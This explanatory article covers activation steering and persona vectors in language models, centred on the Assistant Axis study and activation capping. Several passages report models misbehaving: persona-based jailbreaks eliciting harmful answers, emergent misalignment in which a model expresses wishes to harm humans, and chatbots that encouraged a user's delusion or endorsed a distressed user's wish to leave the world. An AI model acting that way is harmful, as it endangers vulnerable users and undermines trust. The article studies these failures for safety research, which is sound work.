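# What activation steering can and cannot show about a model's identity

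## What is activation steering, and what does "identity" mean in these experiments?

Activation steering is a technique for changing how a large language model behaves by altering its internal state while it runs. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers before it predicts the next piece of text. In steering, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the model's own numbers at one or more of those layers. This can make the model's text more flattering, for example, or more hostile. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, which are the parameters set during training, so the model returns to its usual behaviour once the researcher stops adding the vector.

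Engineers use steering to control models, but researchers also use it as evidence about what a model contains. If adding a "sycophancy" vector makes a chatbot flatter its users, a researcher might conclude that the model represents sycophancy, that it has a sycophantic character, or that the developer's training put that character there. These conclusions differ considerably in strength, and the experiment alone does not establish the last one.

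Steering requires access to a model's weights, so most published experiments use models that anyone can download, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) compared the behaviour of six frontier models, of which only Llama 3.3 70B was suitable for work on activations.

### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a vector, often with thousands of entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe what happens next as traffic on a shared channel. Each layer reads the current vector h, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

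h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector, so after any layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation.

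This additive design makes steering easy. A researcher's vector enters the stream exactly as a layer's output does, and every later layer computes on the sum. The design also explains why researchers look for directions rather than single entries in the list. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream gives the individual coordinates a special role, so a concept can lie along any direction in the space.

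The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Under this hypothesis, adding a concept's direction should push behaviour towards the concept, and measuring how far an activation lies along that direction should show how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

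### How researchers make a steering vector

The standard recipe is a subtraction. The researcher picks a trait, writes prompts that bring it out and prompts that suppress it, runs the model on both sets, and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe a typical set-up in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. For a trait such as "evil", they combined 20 prompts with five wordings of the instruction to produce 100 responses. A second language model, called the judge, scored each response from 0 to 100, separately for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept only the responses that passed both thresholds and averaged the activations over the tokens of each one. They filtered the responses because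 a model does not always do what the prompt asks, and including a polite answer among the "evil" responses would shift the average away from the trait.

Averaging cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as the topic or grammar of the questions, but not features that vary with the trait. If cruel answers are also shorter or blunter than kind ones, the vector will contain some brevity or bluntness too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds its direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned responses and warns that it may also encode differences in content or style.

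One remedy is to make the pairs nearly identical. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used multiple-choice questions in which the two members of a pair differ only in the final answer letter. This removes many confounds, but it also means the trait is extracted from a setting quite unlike conversation. Other groups start from graded scores. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B descriptions of 406 fictional characters, each with questionnaire scores on five personality traits, and used regression to find the direction that best predicts each score. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked more than 2,100 characters on a score and subtracted the average of the bottom ten from the average of the top ten.

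### Adding, measuring and removing, with numbers

Three operations recur in all of this work. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose activations have only two entries. Activations average (5, 6) over responses with the trait and (2, 2) over responses without it. The difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). Now let h = (5, 0) be a new activation.

| Operation | Formula | Result for h = (5, 0) | Position along v afterwards |
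|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (measuring) | h·v | 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3 | 3 (nothing changes) |
| Steering (adding), with α = 2 | h + αv | (5 + 1.2, 0 + 1.6) = (6.2, 1.6) | 5 |
| Ablation (removing) | h − (h·v)v | (5 − 1.8, 0 − 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |

Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, here 2 units. Ablation removes an activation's entire component along the direction, so the size of the change depends on the activation. Here it removes 3 units, and it would remove nothing from an activation that already projects to zero. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the same procedure and credits it to Arditi and colleagues (2024). Steering tests whether adding more of the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

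However, removing a direction can leave a model in an unusual state, just as heavy steering can. In the example, responses without the trait project to 2.8 on average and responses with it to 7.8. Ablation sets the projection to 0, which is lower than both averages and so not a neutral value.

The number α also means little by itself. Panickssery and colleagues mostly used multipliers of 1 or 2, whereas Frising and Balcells found that responses became gibberish above 0.4. These figures can't be compared directly because the vectors have different lengths and are added at different places in the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues address this by multiplying the unit vector by the average size of activations at the layer where it is added, so their coefficient, or dose, is a fraction of that size. The activation (5, 0) has length 5, so α = 2 is a dose of 0.4. The same dose can still have different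 effects in different models. Zai and colleagues, who use a similar scale, got their largest usable effects at doses of up to 0.5 in Llama 3.1 8B, but no more than 0.05 in Gemma 3 4B.

### From "Love" minus "Hate" to persona vectors

The idea behind activation steering predates chatbots. Researchers working on image generators found that shifting a picture's internal code along one direction could produce a smile, and others did arithmetic on word vectors. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues found vectors that made a frozen language model produce chosen sentences, but each vector required a separate optimisation run.

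Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) removed the optimisation step in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Their method, activation addition, needs only one pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the scaled difference while the model continued some other text. The steered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A vector for weddings, added to GPT-2-XL at the best layer, put wedding-related words into more than 90 per cent of completions, compared with about 2 per cent without it.

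A steering vector computed from a single pair is noisy, and Panickssery and colleagues noted that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. Their own method, contrastive activation addition, averages over hundreds of pairs and adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Turner and colleagues had steered topic, sentiment and toxicity. Panickssery and colleagues instead steered seven dispositions, including sycophancy, refusal and willingness to accept correction, in Llama 2 Chat, a model already trained as an assistant. They used a limited range of multipliers because large ones made the text worse.

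Chen and colleagues automated this method in 2025 to produce what they called persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure starts with only a trait's name and a plain-language description. A strong language model writes contrasting system prompts, the target model answers under both kinds, and the difference between its mean activations gives the vector. The traits were mostly undesirable, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The vectors were used for both measurement and steering. Projecting the activation at a prompt's last token onto the vector predicts how strongly the response will show the trait, and a related measure flags training examples that are likely to shift a model's character. Frising and Balcells object that the work covers only a few undesirable behaviours, not personality as a whole.

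*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to 275 roles instead of single traits. It derived the direction of this kind that is now best known, which contrasts a model's ordinary assistant manner with the other characters it can play. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used steered responses to train the behaviour into the model's weights, so the model no longer needs the vector.

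### Traits, personas and trained identity

The word "persona" suggests more than researchers get by subtracting one average from another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that the term has no precise definition for language models and that recent papers use it interchangeably with trait, role and character. Their working definition is a behavioural disposition that a rubric can score. "Evil" counts as a persona under that definition, though in ordinary usage it is a trait, one of the many dispositions that make up a character.

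Strictly, a persona is a character the model can speak as, with a whole set of traits and a manner. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the fullest account of where personas come from. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, must predict what all sorts of people and fictional figures would say next, so it learns to simulate them. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a product, then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. On this view, the Assistant is distinct from the network, roughly as a character is distinct from its author. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely this explains what an AI assistant does.

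A model's default persona is the one it shows when no prompt or intervention pushes it toward another. Lu and colleagues sampled it by asking each model their questions with no system prompt, or with a bland one such as "Respond as yourself". A trained identity is a default persona that post-training produced and that persists across contexts. A single batch of responses cannot establish the persona's origin or its stability.

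Post-training can also change a default persona by accident. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad examples of one narrow kind starts to behave badly in general. In the standard example, a model trained to write insecure code goes on, in conversations unrelated to code, to express a wish to harm humans. Marks and colleagues explain that training on such code makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would slip vulnerabilities into someone's program.

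In these experiments, "identity" means a stable character. Identifying a character doesn't establish which AI is which, or whether a person is talking to the same system today as yesterday. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) distinguishes a character from its bearer because different systems may share a character, and one system may persist through a change of character. Loi grants that researchers may have found a way to causally influence sycophancy, but denies that this would give them the boundaries of a single AI mind.

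### Five claims that a steering result might support

Suppose a researcher extracts a sycophancy vector from a chat model, adds it to the model's activations, and gets more flattery. The researcher might then make any of five claims, ordered here from weakest to strongest.

1. Control: adding the vector makes the model's responses more sycophantic.
2. Carrying: the model itself uses position along this direction to produce flattery.
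3. Default: the model flatters people when nobody steers it or asks it to.
4. Training: post-training produced the flattery.
5. Durability: the flattery persists across subjects, through long conversations and under pressure to stop.

Controlling a behavior with a vector does not show that the model represents the behavior with that vector, because many different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that one can add components to a steering vector that the rest of the network barely responds to. The outputs stay practically the same, so we cannot use them to tell which direction causes the effect. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a direction that turns refusals on and off may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal. Strong steering may also produce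 flattery through a mechanism that the model never uses without steering.

Removal experiments help test whether a direction carries a behaviour. In Llama 3.3 70B, Jalal-Kamali found a direction that raised one kind of response from 0 to 86 per cent when added. Ablating (removing) the direction cut the response's natural rate by more than half, while a random direction of equal size changed nothing. Together, these results are far better evidence that the direction carries the behaviour than the first result alone, although some of the behaviour survived the removal.

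A direction that a model uses may still be inactive most of the time. For example, a model that can write a convincing flatterer in a play has some internal means of doing so, but it may use that means only when a script calls for it. Most steering studies report the difference between steered and unsteered scores, which can be large even when the unsteered score is near zero. Claims about a model's default behavior therefore need their own measurement. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses persona vectors to audit open-weight models and distinguishes between traits that come naturally to a model, traits that steering can add, and traits for which the standard protocol cannot extract a direction.

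A default trait need not come from post-training either, since the base model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. In OLMo-3-7B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract working persona vectors after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Vectors from the base model still steered the finished assistant. They conclude that post-training elicits personas rather than installing them. The evidence covers only four traits, with a replication on one other model of similar size, but it is enough to show that a trait's presence in the assistant doesn't establish that post-training produced it. Establishing that requires comparing the model before and after post-training.

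Finally, training may produce a persona that isn't stable. Developers now use character training, the part of post-training meant to shape personality, and they intend the result to be stable. But Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to their assistant persona. They found that models drifted from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in philosophical conversations about the model's own nature.

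The stronger claims do not guarantee the weaker ones either. Post-training might make a model flatter by default and in every context, while the researcher's vector plays no part in how it does so. Default, training and durability are claims about a trait, rather than about a direction as control and carrying are, so a researcher could test all three without adding a vector to an activation.

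## What did steering along the "Assistant" direction show?

The strongest case so far for an internal default persona is the Assistant Axis study, which Lu and colleagues released in January 2026. They extracted the axis, a direction that contrasts a model's default persona with other characters, from three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Pushing activations along this direction changed who the models claimed to be and how often they gave harmful answers. The study is good evidence that steering can control these behaviors, but weaker evidence about what post-training did to the models. The axis may also have as much to do with role-play as with the Assistant.

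### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues first listed 275 roles, from evaluator and consultant to ghost, hermit and leviathan. Each role had five system prompts telling the model to play it, and each model gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model scored each response from 0, for a refusal, to 3, for playing the part fully, for instance without mentioning being an AI. A response scored 2 if the model still called itself an AI but took on some of the role's manner. The researchers then averaged the activations over each role's responses to get a vector for that role.

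They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions, called components, along which a set of vectors varies most. A small number of components captured 70 per cent of the variation between roles: four in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the first component had analytical and professional roles at one end and fantastical or bohemian ones at the other. Each model's default activation, recorded while it answered questions without playing a role, lay at the professional end.

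The Assistant Axis itself is a simpler calculation:

Assistant Axis = mean default activation − mean role activation

At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 to the first component. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Lu and colleagues prefer the subtraction because the first component may not mean the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the default activation did not lie at either end of that component. The exact choice of roles seems to matter little. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt Qwen's axis from only 30 of the roles and 50 questions, and their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the original.

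### Steering away from the Assistant

To test whether the axis affects a model's identity, Lu and colleagues took the 50 roles closest to the Assistant, such as accountant and secretary, and wrote new system prompts for them. They then asked the model who it was, what its name was, where it came from, whether it was a large language model and whether it was role-playing. A judge model sorted the answers by who seemed to be speaking.

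Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to answer as somebody else. When Qwen was told to be a secretary and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, made by Tongyi Lab. When steered, it said it was Evelyn Carter, an administrative secretary, and in the role of an economist it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Qwen was the most likely of the three to invent a human life, Gemma preferred nonhuman characters, and Llama did each about equally often. With still stronger steering, Llama and Gemma adopted a theatrical, mystical voice whatever the role, and Qwen sometimes did too. A statistician, for example, spoke of "the shimmer of probability". A voice produced by steering this strong may not be a character the model already had.

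Each of these conversations began with an instruction to play a role. Evelyn Carter appeared because the prompt asked for a secretary and steering removed the model's habit of answering as Qwen anyway. That habit varies between models. Llama often took on a human persona without steering, and when told to be a planner, it introduced itself as Ethan Thompson. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model gives up its default persona when asked to play a role.

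### Steering towards the Assistant

Steering in the opposite direction matters for safety because of persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that get harmful answers by telling the model to play someone who would give them. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question, covering 44 kinds of harm. Without steering, the models gave harmful responses to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of these combinations, compared with between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent when the same kind of question came without the persona, so nearly all the harmful responses depended on the persona.

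Steering towards the Assistant substantially reduced harmful responses. Refusals rose slightly in some models, but the models usually still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. Steering away raised the rate of harmful responses only a little, though it was already high, and strong steering damaged the text. A judge model scored the responses, and its judgements matched a human's on 91.6 per cent of a sample of 200.

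The preference for redirecting over refusing fits a measurement in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026). In a Llama and a Qwen model, the Assistant Axis was nearly at right angles to the direction that controls refusal, with cosine similarities of −0.118 and −0.060. Adding the axis therefore has little effect along the refusal direction at that layer, although later layers could still turn a change in persona into a refusal.

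Some of the harmless answers look more like the model losing track of the question than like good judgement. When Qwen was playing a human trafficker and was asked how it chose its targets, it drifted under steering into advice on assessing job candidates. When it was playing a cyberbully and was asked how to turn opinion against other people's looks, it offered tips on promoting self-esteem. These answers are safer than the unsteered ones, but the harm rate cannot show whether the model recognised the danger or only shifted towards generic professional advice.

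### When a conversation moves the model

Lu and colleagues also measured models' projections onto the axis without steering. They had three other language models play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Each of the three target models had 100 conversations of each kind, lasting up to 15 turns. Projections mostly stayed in the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing. They fell much lower in the therapy and philosophy conversations, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. This happened in all three target models and with all three simulated users.

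Much of the movement is a response to whatever the user has just written, rather than the gradual loss of character that the term suggests. The content of the latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the projection of the next response, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the projection had moved since the previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the projection high, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature lowered it. Requests to write in a particular voice also lowered it, but complying with them isn't obviously a failure of identity, since the model is doing what the user wanted.

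The movement can also reverse. In one conversation, a jailbreak got Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, and it consistently gave unethical advice. As the user went on to ask for ordinary explanations, the projection rose back to the Assistant's range. Qwen then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

The paper tested whether a low projection onto the Assistant direction predicts bad behaviour by giving the model one of 275 roles, asking it an innocuous question, and then asking a harmful one. It used 2,750 first turns and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The projection in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful responses in the second, with r between 0.39 and 0.52, accounting for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. First-turn responses near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Farther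 from that end, the rate of harmful responses depended heavily on the role. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. The projection seems to indicate whether the model has left its usual persona, but not which persona it has adopted.

This correlation doesn't show that the position on the axis causes the harmful answer. The role prompt remains in the conversation during the second turn, so it could cause both the low projection and the harmful answer.

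### Putting a floor under the projection

Activation capping is a more direct test. If leaving the Assistant's range makes harmful answers more likely, preventing the model from leaving should make them rarer. Lu and colleagues set a minimum projection τ at several layers and applied this rule to every token:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the unit vector along the axis. When the projection h·v is above τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. When the projection is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. In the earlier example, the activation (5, 0) had a projection of 3 along v = (0.6, 0.8). If τ is 4, the rule adds v once, giving (5.6, 0.8), which has a projection of 4. Ordinary steering would move every activation, including those already well inside the Assistant's range.

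They tried various floors and ranges of layers in Qwen and Llama. The best results came from capping eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the floor close to the average projection of the Assistant's responses. These settings reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on four benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few settings improved them slightly. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives the reduction as roughly 50 per cent in its summary. Both figures are for the best settings found in a search, so the effect might well be smaller on new prompts.

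Capping also changed the models' replies in several long conversations that had gone badly. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that they had awakened a conscious AI, and told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged, and Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The researchers had set up these conversations to provoke bad behaviour, so the replays show that capping can help but not how often it would.

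### The same axis in base models

Lu and colleagues used base models to see what the axis contained before post-training. They took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models. They gave these models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 continuations of each opening at every steering strength.

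Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers with supportive or professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious. Lu and colleagues infer that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters already represented in the base model, and that post-training later adds other associations, such as being an AI. This agrees with Moskvoretskii and colleagues' finding that persona vectors form early in pretraining.

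A second comparison gave even closer agreement. Lu and colleagues fed the role-play responses of post-trained Gemma to base Gemma and computed the role vectors again. For every role, the two models' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99, and the first principal components matched at 0.93. Because both models processed the same text, the result shows only that post-training barely changed how Gemma encodes a passage already written in character. It doesn't show that base Gemma would have written such a passage, or that it had any preference for the Assistant.

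### How far "Assistant" means "not role-playing"

Subtracting the averages cancels anything the default persona shares with the 275 roles. If a model is polite, patient and eager to help both as itself and as a geographer, the axis doesn't include those qualities, even if they are central to the Assistant's character.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found that much is shared in this way. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a small number of learned features, to study Gemma 3 4B. They compared the model's default responses with its responses as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and with stories it wrote. One feature makes the model validate the user's feelings, which is typical Assistant behaviour. It was active in at least 99.5 per cent of responses by the default persona and by all four characters. Features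 linked to the model's artificial nature were also often active during role-play. But the people in its stories mostly lacked these features.

Danilov and colleagues found that role-play adds something to the model's default activity, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode. One of the two features they tie most closely to this mode was active in 7.7 per cent of default responses but more than 90 per cent of responses for each character. Strengthening these features made the text more literary and the character fuller, while suppressing them made the model sound like an assistant describing how it would play the part. They then built their own default-versus-persona axis, and steering with features of this kind moved activations along it significantly more than steering with random features did. They use that axis only as a measuring scale and do not claim to have found a unique Assistant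 direction. Their main experiments cover one small model, four characters and emotional conversations, although they confirmed the key findings in Llama 3.1 8B. If larger models work the same way, the Assistant Axis may largely measure whether the model is immersed in a part.

The Assistant direction also reflects writing style. When Yoo and colleagues extracted Qwen's axis separately in 31 languages, the Assistant end usually lined up with a feature for explanatory, encyclopedic phrasing, and the other end with one for vivid, poetic language. In English, the words most closely associated with the Assistant end included "recommendations" and "assistance", while those for the other end included "eternal" and "forever". Steering strongly toward the poetic end might therefore produce mystical prose, whether or not a mystical persona lay behind it.

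Yoo and colleagues also found that the axis varies with language. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise explains little of the difference between the Swahili and English axes, since two independent extractions of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886. Languages with less text on the web tended to have axes less like the English one. In all 30 other languages, the model's average default activation was also below the floor that Lu and colleagues chose for capping. Capping at that floor was meant to preserve the Assistant's ordinary behaviour in English, but it would therefore alter that behaviour in every other language tested.

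The effect of steering depended much less on the choice of axis. In nine languages other than English, steering towards the Assistant cut the rate of harmful responses to a persona jailbreak from 51.1 per cent to 22.9 per cent, and steering away raised it to 57.7 per cent. Steering away along the language's own axis raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering away along the English one. Different vectors again had much the same effect, which leaves open whether the model has one representation of the Assistant or many.

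### Was a random direction tried?

Adding any large vector disturbs a model, which may cause it to fail to follow a jailbreak. The usual check is to repeat the intervention with a random vector of the same size. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of this kind of control, real steering vectors changed the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while three kinds of control vector changed it by close to zero.

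The Assistant Axis study reports no steering along a random direction, and Lu and colleagues did not try capping along one either. The study's appendices do repeat the main experiments with the first principal component in place of the axis. Steering with that component had similar effects, but capping with it was less effective against jailbreaks. The choice between two related directions therefore matters somewhat, but the component is too similar to the axis to serve as a random control. Yoo and colleagues did include a random direction in their steering test, though the differences they report in detail are between the English axis and each language's own.

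General damage to the model is unlikely to explain all of the results, because pushing in opposite directions moved the harmful rate in opposite directions, and capping left the benchmark scores intact. The missing control matters most for the size of the effect. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 60 per cent reduction a similar push along a different direction would have produced.

### Which of the five claims do the results support?

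The best-supported claim is that steering along the "Assistant" direction can control a model's behavior. Steering changed the models' stated identities and their harmful responses in three model families, and Yoo and colleagues reproduced the effect on harmful responses in Qwen with new prompts in other languages.

The evidence that the axis carries the default persona is decent but incomplete. Capping is the most relevant experiment because it blocked a movement along the axis that the jailbreak had caused, and this removed much of the harm. About 40 per cent remained, so other parts of the computation must matter too. Lu and colleagues did not ablate the axis, which would have been a harder test. A model can also move along the axis without that movement accounting for the change of interest. *Social Priors* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on four different pictures of what AI users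 are like. All four moved away from the Assistant along the axis, and the one trained on the antisocial picture moved furthest. Yet capping the axis did not change how far the models endorsed the world they had learned about.

Whether these models are Assistants by default is partly a matter of definition, because the positive end of the axis is wherever the default activation lies. If post-training had produced a sarcastic default persona, the same subtraction would have given an axis pointing towards sarcasm, and Lu and colleagues could have called that the Assistant. The principal components provide independent evidence, because in three models the default persona lay beside the consultant and evaluator roles, which the method did not guarantee. Without steering, the models also identified themselves as AI systems, often even when a prompt gave them another role.

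The base-model results are evidence against the idea that post-training created the whole axis. They don't show how much post-training added, because steering a base model towards writing as a helpful person does not measure how often it would do so without steering. Lu and colleagues make the moderate claim that post-training moves a model towards a region of persona space that largely existed already.

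In the case studies, behaviour worsened as the projection onto the Assistant direction fell, which supports Lu and colleagues' conclusion that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant persona. But the evidence comes mostly from simulated users and from three models that were not at the frontier and did no extended reasoning. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations, measuring behaviour instead of activations. It found substantial drift in some of them during long coding sessions, whereas Lu and colleagues' models had stayed close to the Assistant for 15 turns of coding. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one barely at all. But they were continuing transcripts that another model had produced, so how far each would drift in a session of its own is untested.

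## Does a direction that predicts a trait also carry it?

A direction that predicts a trait does not necessarily carry it. Researchers often look for a trait inside a model by training a probe, a simple and usually linear function that predicts the trait from the model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the trait correlates with position along the probe's direction. The direction carries the trait only if the model's later layers use that position to produce the behaviour, and they may use something else that varies with it.

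### A model with two coordinates

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, and the later layers compute how much the model flatters its user from a alone:

flattery = 2a

An earlier layer writes almost the same value to both coordinates, so b equals a plus a little noise. If a has a variance of 1 across conversations and the noise has a variance of 0.04, a probe that reads only b explains 96 per cent of the variation in flattery (R² = 1/1.04). Ordinary conversations provide almost no evidence that b has no effect, because a and b rise and fall together.

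Steering distinguishes directions that carry a trait from directions that only predict it. The table starts from the activation (1, 1) and adds a vector of length 1 in each of three directions. The probe's prediction is 1.92b, the best fit to the data.

| Vector added | New activation | Probe's prediction | Actual flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1.9 | 2 |
| Along b | (1, 2) | 3.8 | 2 |
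| Along a | (2, 1) | 1.9 | 4 |
| Along the difference of averages | (1.71, 1.71) | 3.3 | 3.4 |

Steering along b doubles the probe's prediction but doesn't change the flattery, so a researcher who checked only the probe would think the steering had worked. The last row uses the standard method for making a steering vector. Flattering and neutral responses differ equally in a and b, so the vector points along both. It controls flattery fairly well, even though its b component has no effect on flattery.

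A probe can also rely on a coordinate that has no relation to the trait. If a is now the trait plus noise from the topic of conversation, and b is that noise alone, the best probe is a − b, which cancels the noise and recovers the trait exactly. This probe gives b as much weight as a, although b alone predicts nothing about the trait. The difference of averages lies entirely along a, because the noise averages out. So the best direction for reading a trait need not be the best one for changing it. Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain imaging in 2014, and it applies to any linear probe.

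Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this gap in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions ranging from one that corrects for noise, as a − b does, to the plain difference of averages, and compared them at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered it best. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time, while the difference of averages did so 60 to 89 per cent of the time. For truthfulness, however, the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of averages. For sentiment the two steered about equally well, so the size of the gap depends on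 the concept.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) offers an explanation for why some readable directions have so little effect on the output. In four models, the output was sensitive to movement along only a few dozen directions at a time, around 1 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions. Restricting probes to directions that did affect the output improved steering by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, and lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. The ordinary probes had evidently been using directions much like b.

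The sensitive directions also changed with the context, and the same vector could promote a concept in one passage and suppress it in another. A direction that does nothing in one setting may therefore have an effect in another, which limits what a failed steering experiment can show. Shafran and Geva measured concepts by the probability of associated words, which is very different from measuring a personality trait, but the same difficulty arises in two studies of traits.

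### Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B

Frising and Balcells worked with the Big Five, the dimensions psychologists most often use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. They scored 406 fictional characters by having the model complete a 50-item questionnaire as each character and briefly explain its answers. They then put these explanations into a prompt as the character's description, asked the model ten general questions and recorded its activations. For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of characters with the same score before running the regression.

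The directions worked well as probes. Frising and Balcells prompted the model with adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait, and the projections separated the two groups cleanly, most clearly in the middle and later layers. The directions had therefore captured more than the wording of the questionnaire. But the adjective was in the prompt each time, so the projection may reflect the personality the prompt describes rather than a disposition that shapes the model's answers.

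In the first steering test, a forced choice, the model saw ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and had to pick the five that suited it best. With the best vector, its choices moved steadily from introverted to extraverted as the steering strength increased. Other ways of extracting the vector worked less reliably, and vectors taken from the last token of the prompt failed, even though directions from that position had separated the adjectives. The researchers showed this result only for extraversion, and half of the statements came from the questionnaire they had used to find the direction.

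Frising and Balcells then added a description of an extravert to the prompt, and steering stopped having any visible effect. They conclude that explicit instructions override the vector. But the test was coarse, because the model could only choose among ten statements. Steering towards introversion could weaken its preference without changing any choice, and steering towards extraversion had little room to show an effect. The result does establish that the description influenced the answers more than a vector of usable strength did.

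The researchers saw little change in open-ended answers, such as an account of a difficult decision. They judged this by reading the outputs, without scoring them, and they acknowledge that personality might show only subtly in such answers. Their steering method could also explain the result. They added the vector at every layer but only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the user's prompt. Steering at a single token may be enough to change a short choice but have little influence on a long answer.

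Other methods have steered these traits in longer text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, added difference-of-averages vectors for personality traits to a smaller Llama model, and a judge model gave its open-ended answers an average trait score of 90.8 out of 100. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), which steers with features from a sparse autoencoder, reports that increasing agreeableness improved results on tasks such as anger management but slightly worsened them on tasks that call for self-assertion. Frising and Balcells' result is therefore best read as a failure of the particular vectors they used and the way they added them, not as evidence that language models lack usable directions for personality.

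### Two equally accurate probes in an agent

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports what looks like a real case of the idle coordinate b. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, worked as an agent that could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Yap studied five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. For each, Yap ran contrasting prompts, trained a probe on the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the activations, and converted the probe's weights into a steering vector. Yap ran 50 tasks without steering and the same 50 under each of 35 steering conditions, for a total of 1,800 episodes.

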